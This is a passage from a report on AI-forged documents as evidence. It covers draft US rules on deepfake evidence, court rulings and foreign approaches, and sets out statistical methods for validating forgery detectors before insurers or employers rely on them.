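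The fakes were poor enough that the judge recognised them without a detector. She was also suspicious of the plaintiffs' other evidence, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine it. Her ruling may deter amateurs, but it offers little guidance on well-made forgeries.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, collected several rulings from 2026 in the May papers. All concern recordings:

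| Case | Basis for calling the item fake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court | A person who had held the videos had technical skills | Videos excluded, by 4 votes to 3 |
| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa | None | Video admitted |
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, federal court in Nevada | A jolt in surveillance footage | Claim rejected after sworn statements and an expert's report |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, federal court in Virginia | The defendant's denial that the voice was his | Recording accepted because a witness knew his voice |
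| *United States v. Martinez*, federal court in California | The defendant's claim that wiretaps were fabricated | Request to inspect the recording equipment refused, and the argument left for the jury |

The New York judges disagreed about what courts should require when forgery is merely possible. The majority thought that matching a video to a real room proved little, because a forger can alter only part of a real video. The dissenters objected that any party could now allege a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert. The majority's point applies equally to AI-edited documents. A genuine letterhead, the right account number and real transactions don't show that the name on a bank statement is genuine.

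### The draft deepfake rule

A second draft, Rule 901(c), addresses that disagreement in two steps. A party who says generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party succeeds, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The rule would cover documents because its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text and images.

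The second step would change the result in some cases. In *Burnley*, testimony from a witness who knew the defendant's voice was enough. Capra thinks such testimony is too little once someone has produced real evidence of a deepfake, because a good fake can fool people who know the voice. Likewise, a payroll clerk who testifies that a payslip "looks like ours" may have missed a careful AI edit.

A detector's alarm might satisfy the first step if the detector's false positive rate is very low or other evidence already points to forgery. If the challenger cannot give that rate, the judge cannot weigh the alarm. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Capra suggested listing other facts that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held a file, and the absence of the original file. Most of these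 suit documents well, but judges should be careful with the last one, since many honest people have only a screenshot or a scan.

Opponents of the draft argue that courts have seen few deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. These figures leave out fakes that nobody challenged and give little idea of how often forged payslips or invoices reach court. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment that prosecutors later dropped, though nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

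Ed Cheng, a law professor quoted in the May papers, makes a more basic objection. He argues that as fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them, so the existing rules will be adequate. Capra replies that many fakes could fool jurors before they adjust. Even afterwards, jurors would distrust genuine items as much as forged ones. For documents, Capra's reply seems stronger, because asking the issuer can often establish whether one is genuine, and the second step gives the side relying on the document a reason to ask.

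The draft rule applies only to generative AI, partly because a broader rule might burden the use of security footage that software had merely sharpened. This limit matters more for documents than for video. A forger can alter a bank statement with an ordinary PDF editor, and the side relying on the statement would then face only the low standard of Rule 901. The insurer might have excellent proof that a statement is forged without knowing which tool the forger used. A rule covering fabrication by any means would avoid this problem.

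### Where the proposals stand

Neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) is in force. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 among the amendments released for public comment in August 2026, but neither AI proposal. In May the committee had decided that an amendment on deepfakes was "not warranted" for now, but it wanted wording ready in case that changed.

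The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told it that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Fu and colleagues' success in retraining a detector on photographs of documents is some evidence against her prediction. The committee does not appear to have voted since then to publish either draft. Capra estimated that approval for comment in May 2026 would have allowed Rule 901(c) to take effect in December 2028, so a year's delay makes December 2029 the earliest likely date.

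### Canada, and England and Wales

Canada is relying mainly on existing law. In recent non-binding guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council asks judges to watch for fabricated evidence and for false claims that genuine evidence is fake (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Judges should not accept a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology exists, nor dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

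England and Wales regulate forensic examiners as well as the evidence they present. Since October 2023, a statutory code from the Forensic Science Regulator has required providers of the criminal forensic work it covers to validate their methods. A breach does not automatically exclude the evidence, but a court may take it into account. Methods should therefore be tested before trial, when there is time to do it properly. The code is aimed at criminal justice, so it would not stop an insurer from rejecting a claim based on an untested detector's score.

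### Who should have to prove it?

People who know that AI can forge documents can dismiss genuine evidence more easily, an effect called the liar's dividend. For example, a borrower could disown a real loan agreement. The problem is older than current image generators. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 another federal court set aside a verdict for the defendant after the defence lawyer had baselessly called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured".

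Judges can therefore already stop some of these arguments, but they don't always. In *Amyda*, the defendant told the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. The federal survey suggests that most judges would give an unsupported "deepfake" objection no weight when deciding whether to admit an item, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

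The two-step approach seems to divide the work fairly in most civil disputes. Asking the challenger for a specific reason protects honest people from having to prove that every receipt is real. Once the challenger gives a reason, the side relying on the document usually has better access to the original file and its issuer. A receipt from a shop that has closed is harder, because an honest customer may have nothing more to offer.

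Criminal cases need more care, because the prosecution may hold everything a defendant needs to show fabrication. In *Martinez*, the court refused the defendant access to the recording equipment, which he said would reveal the alterations. Under the draft rule, he would have to produce evidence of fabrication before the judge would consider his claim. Courts that require such evidence should therefore give defendants the original files, and a way to pay for an examiner, before deciding that they have failed to produce it.

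## What validation should a detector pass before an institution relies on it?

When an insurer or employer rejects someone's document, a judge will usually never examine the detector, so the institution has to test it before relying on it. As of early December 2026, no published standard appears to cover the detection of AI-forged receipts, invoices, payslips or bank statements.

### What existing standards require

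Many forensic laboratories are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of every kind. It treats validation as objective evidence that a method meets the requirements of its intended use. In *Validation in Forensic Science*, a NIST guide, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2025) divide validation into defining the use and its requirements, measuring how the method performs within those limits, and deciding whether that performance is good enough. They warn that neither this standard nor the newer ISO 21043 series for forensic science guarantees valid results or gives detailed guidance on running a validation study.

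The ISO 21043 series applies to every forensic discipline, so an examiner could follow it when giving an opinion on a payslip. Its part on interpretation, ISO (2025), covers opinions based on either human judgement or a statistical model. But each laboratory has to decide how many forgeries to test, which generators to include and how many mistakes to accept.

The US standards for document examiners mostly concern paper. OSAC's *Forensic Document Examination Subcommittee* lists standards on handwriting, alterations, indentations, and charred or soaked documents. The alterations standard, as quoted by OSAC, defines them as changes made by "physical, chemical, or mechanical means", such as erasures. That definition is a poor fit for a digit repainted in a photograph. A revision began in January 2026, but OSAC's announcement (2026) still describes the subject as handwriting, inks, papers and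 obliterated entries. ASB Standard 201, on "financial, identification, and other authorized documents", might fill part of the gap, but it is still in development.

For examiners of digital images, the US working group SWGDE publishes separate guidance. Its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) recommends looking for signs of computer generation in details such as skin, hair and fingers, which a receipt does not have. It also recommends examining several images of the same subject, because a trained examiner may miss changes to a single image. A claims handler could ask for a second photograph of a receipt, but a forger can print a fake and photograph it repeatedly. The guidance requires an independent review of each result and advises limiting irrelevant information, but does not require a measured error rate.

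NIST's work on detectors comes closest to what an insurer needs. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a programme description updated in August 2026, promises guidelines and a practice kit of genuine and manipulated media with scoring software. The guidelines would teach examiners to test software themselves, using files as badly compressed as those in real cases and output from generators newer than the ones the detector was trained on. In an early experiment for the programme, Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024), in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, tested two detectors trained on older generators. One performed poorly on images from newer generators and the other performed adequately, so a buyer can't assume either result.

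NIST's evaluations are limited by their test material. The *GenAI* deepfake evaluation uses invented faces, face swaps and body swaps, and the 2026 challenges cover text, images, watermarks and audio but have no task on business documents. The planned guidelines also summarise performance with the AUC, which does not give the error rate at the threshold an institution will use.

### The steps, and where they come from

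An institution can still build a reasonable test from this guidance and the failures researchers have found. In the table, "inference" marks a recommendation that follows from the evidence on detectors and reviewers but does not come from a published standard.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Define what an alarm will trigger and what each kind of error costs | Swofford and colleagues for defining the use; weighing the costs is an inference |
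| Collect genuine and forged documents like those the institution receives | PCAST |
| Include current generators and ordinary handling | NIST |
| Fix the threshold in advance and test blind | PCAST |
| Report both error rates with confidence bounds for each document type | Swofford and colleagues |
| Report them for different groups of people | Inference |
| Test the reviewer and the detector together | Inference |
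| Run a silent trial on live documents | Inference |

The sample sizes, probabilities and retesting rules that follow are also inferences, apart from the statistical formulas behind them.

### Building the test

The test documents should come from the institution's own intake, because a detector's performance on documents from elsewhere is a poor predictor of its performance on the institution's. Zhao and colleagues, whose corresponding author works for the detector company Scam.ai, found an extreme case in which the DocTamper detector, at the standard threshold, had an F1 of 0.914 on its own kind of test image and 0.045 on a set of altered receipts.

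Staff should pick genuine documents at random from recent months, because a hand-picked set tends to leave out the creased and badly lit ones. They can confirm some of these with the issuers and, with the document holders' permission, make forged versions of them. The forgeries should come from several current generators and editing apps, and include a few made by older methods, which still accounted for about three in ten of the fake receipts AppZen caught this spring. The test should also include genuine documents with highlighting or a tidied background, because customers send those.

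Genuine and forged test files should go through the same messaging apps, screenshots and scanners, and then through the institution's own upload page. One detector that Zhao and colleagues tested reads only the top-left 1,024 × 1,024 pixels of a larger image. On identity cards, about 79% of the forged pixels were outside that area, so the detector could not find them. A test on small, neatly cropped files would have missed this problem.

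The institution should set the threshold on one group of documents and test the detector on another. Before the test, it should write down the threshold, the pass mark, and how it will count files for which the software gives no result. The vendor should not see the test files, and the employee who runs them should not know which are forged. If the detector fails and somebody adjusts the threshold, the next test needs new documents because the old ones have been used for tuning.

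### How many documents are enough?

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of genuine documents. The chance that it flags none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A test on 300 genuine documents with no false alarms shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents with no false alarms. These bounds come from dividing 3 by the number of documents, a shortcut that overstates the bound for very small samples. For ten documents with no false alarms, the shortcut gives 30%, while PCAST's calculation gives 26%.

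Every false alarm raises the number of documents needed:

| Rate to rule out | Genuine documents needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and a good detector can easily fail a test of minimum size. If a detector's actual false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the bottom row, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 documents without a false alarm. At 0.01% the chance is 74%. A buyer who wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% should therefore plan for more than 3,000 documents.

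The formula also assumes that the documents are independent. Thirty invoices from one supplier share a template, so a detector that wrongly flags one may flag all thirty. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of documents from each supplier and r is the correlation between the results for two of them. With 3,000 invoices from 100 suppliers and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 770 independent invoices. The upper bound is then 0.4% instead of 0.1%. Adding invoices from new suppliers helps more than adding the same number from existing suppliers.

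The test also needs enough forged documents. If the detector catches 27 of 30, its true detection rate could be as low as 76%. If it catches 90 of 100, the rate could be as low as 84%. Dividing this lower bound by the upper bound on the false alarm rate gives a worst-case likelihood ratio for an alarm. If the detector catches 90 of 100 forgeries and flags none of 300 genuine documents, the ratio could be as low as 84. If 1% of the documents examined are forged, only 46% of alarms would then be correct, even though the detector made no false alarms in the test. If it flagged none of 3,000 genuine documents, the figure would be 89%.

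An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate on some kinds of material, which is why Swofford and colleagues want laboratories to record each test result with the type, quality and condition of the material. Suppose a detector is tested on 2,700 exported PDFs and 300 phone photographs, and wrongly flags 3 of the PDFs and 15 of the photographs. Its overall false positive rate is 0.6%, but the observed rate for photographs is 5%, and the true rate could be nearly 8%.

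People who send phone photographs may be disproportionately older, poorer or self-employed, so an insurer that looks only at the overall false alarm rate could keep accusing the same customers. Few institutions know their customers' ethnicity or first language, but they can compare false alarms by the document's language, its country of issue, how it arrived and whether it was handwritten. To rule out a false alarm rate of 1% for each of six groups, an insurer needs at least 300 genuine documents from each, or 1,800 in all.

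### How sure to be before acting

PCAST noted in its addendum that the acceptable error rate depends on context. Sending a second photograph takes a customer a few minutes, but if she is called a forger, she may lose the claim and her insurance. The next table shows the highest false-alarm rate an institution could accept, depending on how sure it might want to be that a flagged document is forged. It assumes a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 90% and no evidence except the alarm. The levels of certainty are suggestions, as no standard sets them.

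| Decision | Suggested chance that the document is forged | Highest tolerable false positive rate | Genuine documents needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for another document | 15% | 5% | 60 |
| Hold a payment while somebody checks | 50% | 0.9% | 330 |
| Refuse a claim | 95% | 0.05% | 6,300 |
| Dismiss an employee or testify to forgery | 99% | 0.009% | 33,000 |

Almost no institution can meet the requirements in the last two rows, so a score alone should never settle those decisions. Other evidence is much easier to obtain. Suppose the account number on a flagged invoice also differs from the supplier's earlier one. If that mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 20 and is independent of the alarm, about 310 clean documents are enough for 95%. A supplier's statement that it never issued the invoice can make the detector's result almost irrelevant.

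Employers check the same people repeatedly, so each person's risk of a false alarm grows. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest employee who submits 200 receipts in a year has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In a company of 1,000 such employees, the detector would flag about 180 honest people a year. A manager who dismissed everyone it flagged would soon dismiss innocent staff, even with a detector far better than most that researchers have tested. Before dismissing anyone, the employer should ask the shop or check the card record, show the employee the evidence, and allow time for a response.

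In court, even a large trial run by the insurer may not be enough, because an insurer defending a refused claim does not meet PCAST's condition that testers have no stake in the outcome. Swofford and colleagues also point out that approving a method for general use does not make it suitable for every case. For example, if the trial included no screenshots, an expert has little basis for giving an error rate for a screenshot.

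A detector needs some testing even for low-stakes uses. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers*, guidance for criminal cases in England and Wales, says a method should be validated before it is used in live casework, even if police will use the result only as intelligence.

### Testing the reviewer and running a silent trial

An office's error rate depends on both its detector and the people who review the detector's alarms. In the example of 10,000 claims, the detector wrongly flagged 495 genuine documents. If reviewers upheld 36% of those alarms, about the rate at which Tan and colleagues' participants rejected genuine photographs, the insurer would wrongly accuse about 180 customers. If reviewers trusted the software and upheld 80%, it would wrongly accuse about 400. Testing the software alone would show the same 5% false-alarm rate in both cases.

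To measure the difference, the insurer can divide the test documents into two halves. Each reviewer judges one half without a score. For the other half, she records a verdict, sees the score, and then makes a final decision. Half the reviewers get the halves the other way round, so that neither condition has the easier documents. If the score makes final decisions worse, the insurer should use the detector only to choose which files people read.

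Reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to look harder than usual. PCAST gives the example of U.S. airport screeners, whose agency sends weapons and explosives through checkpoints in luggage without telling them. An insurer can similarly put test files into reviewers' ordinary work, at a rate close to the real base rate, as long as it can remove them before anyone pays or refuses a claim.

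The last step is a silent trial, in which the detector scores live documents for a few months but the staff who decide claims never see the scores. A separate employee checks the flagged documents with their issuers, without contacting the customers. Payments go ahead as usual unless an issuer says the document is not genuine.

A silent trial measures the false positive rate cheaply, because the insurer only has to confirm the flagged documents. Suppose the detector scores 3,000 documents, of which 30 are forged, and catches 27 of those. If its false positive rate is 5%, it flags about 176 documents, and confirming them at £5 a call costs £880. If the rate is 0.1%, it flags about 30, which cost £150 to check. The unflagged documents don't need confirming because none of them can be a false positive. The rate should be calculated from genuine documents only, but leaving the 30 or so forgeries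 in the total makes almost no difference.

Some issuers won't answer, so the insurer should calculate the false-alarm rate twice, first leaving out the unanswered alarms and then counting them all as false. With no confirmed false alarms in 3,000 documents and five unanswered, the upper bound is 0.1% by the first method and 0.35% by the second. The detection rate still has to come from the test forgeries, so its accuracy depends on how realistic they are.

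### When to test again

Validation lapses when something important changes. NIST's planned guidelines call for periodic reassessment against new threats, and for checks after every software update that nothing has become worse. A NIST primer for courts likewise treats further tuning of a method as a modification, after which the laboratory has to re-evaluate whatever the change affects. For document detectors, the rules might be:

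| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A popular new image generator or editing app appears | Detection rate, on new forgeries made from stored originals |
| The vendor updates the detector, or the institution moves the threshold | Both rates, on the stored test set and some fresh documents |
| The institution accepts a new document type or a new way of sending documents | Both rates, on new genuine and forged documents |
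| New upload software resizes or compresses files differently | Both rates, with the stored originals passed through the new software |

The first change, a new generator, will be the most common. The insurer could quickly test the detector on 60 forgeries from that generator. If the detector catches all of them, its miss rate is probably below 5%. If it misses several, the insurer can stop treating a clean score as reassuring and ask issuers about more of the unflagged claims until the vendor improves the detector.

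Vendors may update online detectors without telling anyone. An insurer can notice changes by submitting the same 50 files every week and comparing the scores. A conventional detector should give each file the same score every time, so any difference is a reason to ask the vendor what changed. The vendor should not have access to the rest of the test set, because a detector trained on the test files will do better on them than on other files. Even without a known change, a full retest every six months seems sensible while generators are improving this fast.

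### Records and appeals

For each document, the institution should keep the original file, the detector's version, the threshold, the score, the reviewer's verdict before and after seeing the score, and anything the issuer said about the document. It also needs to record files for which the detector gave no result. With these records, an outsider can reconstruct a disputed decision, and the institution can see whether one branch or kind of customer gets most of the false alarms.

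People who are wrongly flagged often can't tell why, and a letter that says only "Our system detected an irregularity" gives them nothing to answer. The letter should name the document and the problem, for instance that the account number differs from the one on an earlier invoice. It should also list the kinds of proof that would settle the matter, including options for people who have no original file or whose document came from a shop that has closed. If the only reason is a detector's score, the institution should keep checking before it asks the person to respond.

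A different person should decide the appeal and look at the original file before reading the score or the first verdict. SWGDE asks for independent review by someone with comparable training and recommends blind verification. The same arrangement suits an insurer, although few claims departments employ two trained examiners and some would have to pay an outside one.

If the appeal succeeds, the insurer has to pay the claim, remove the suspicion from the customer's record, notify any fraud database operator or other company that received it, and review earlier decisions that relied on the same kind of alarm. If one plumber's template set off the detector, his other customers were probably flagged too. Successful appeals can warn of a problem, but their number can't be used as an error rate because many honest people never appeal.

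### Is this too slow and expensive?

Vendors and managers can fairly object that forgers will have switched to another generator by the time an insurer has tested a detector on 3,000 documents. Swofford and colleagues acknowledge that good validation studies can be complex and costly, and that many laboratories have to run them alone.

However, a new generator changes only the forgeries, so the half of the test that uses 3,000 genuine documents remains useful until the detector or the intake changes. The forged set is small, and the edits cost little (about a cent each for Wu and colleagues). The larger expense is the staff time to choose originals and check that each forgery is convincing.

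Institutions can also share the work of validation, as Swofford and colleagues recommend for laboratories. A group of insurers could maintain one set of forgeries and test detectors on it once for the whole group whenever a generator or a detector changes. False positive rates are harder to share because each company receives different genuine documents, so each would still need its own silent trial. Those documents also contain customers' bank details and medical information, so the companies would have to exchange results instead of files.

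Vendors could do more of this validation themselves. A buyer can ask for results on named document types from testers the vendor does not pay, including the number of documents, the threshold used, the false positive and false negative rates, and the share of files for which the detector gave no result. It can also ask for advance notice of updates and permission to publish its own findings. A vendor that refuses all of these requests may still have a good product, but the buyer cannot verify that.

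A small employer with 300 receipts a year can't carry out such a procedure. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take a year without a single false alarm, and by then the detector would have changed. The employer can still use an alarm as a reason to ask for a card statement. If it already matches every receipt to a company card payment, it may not need a detector.
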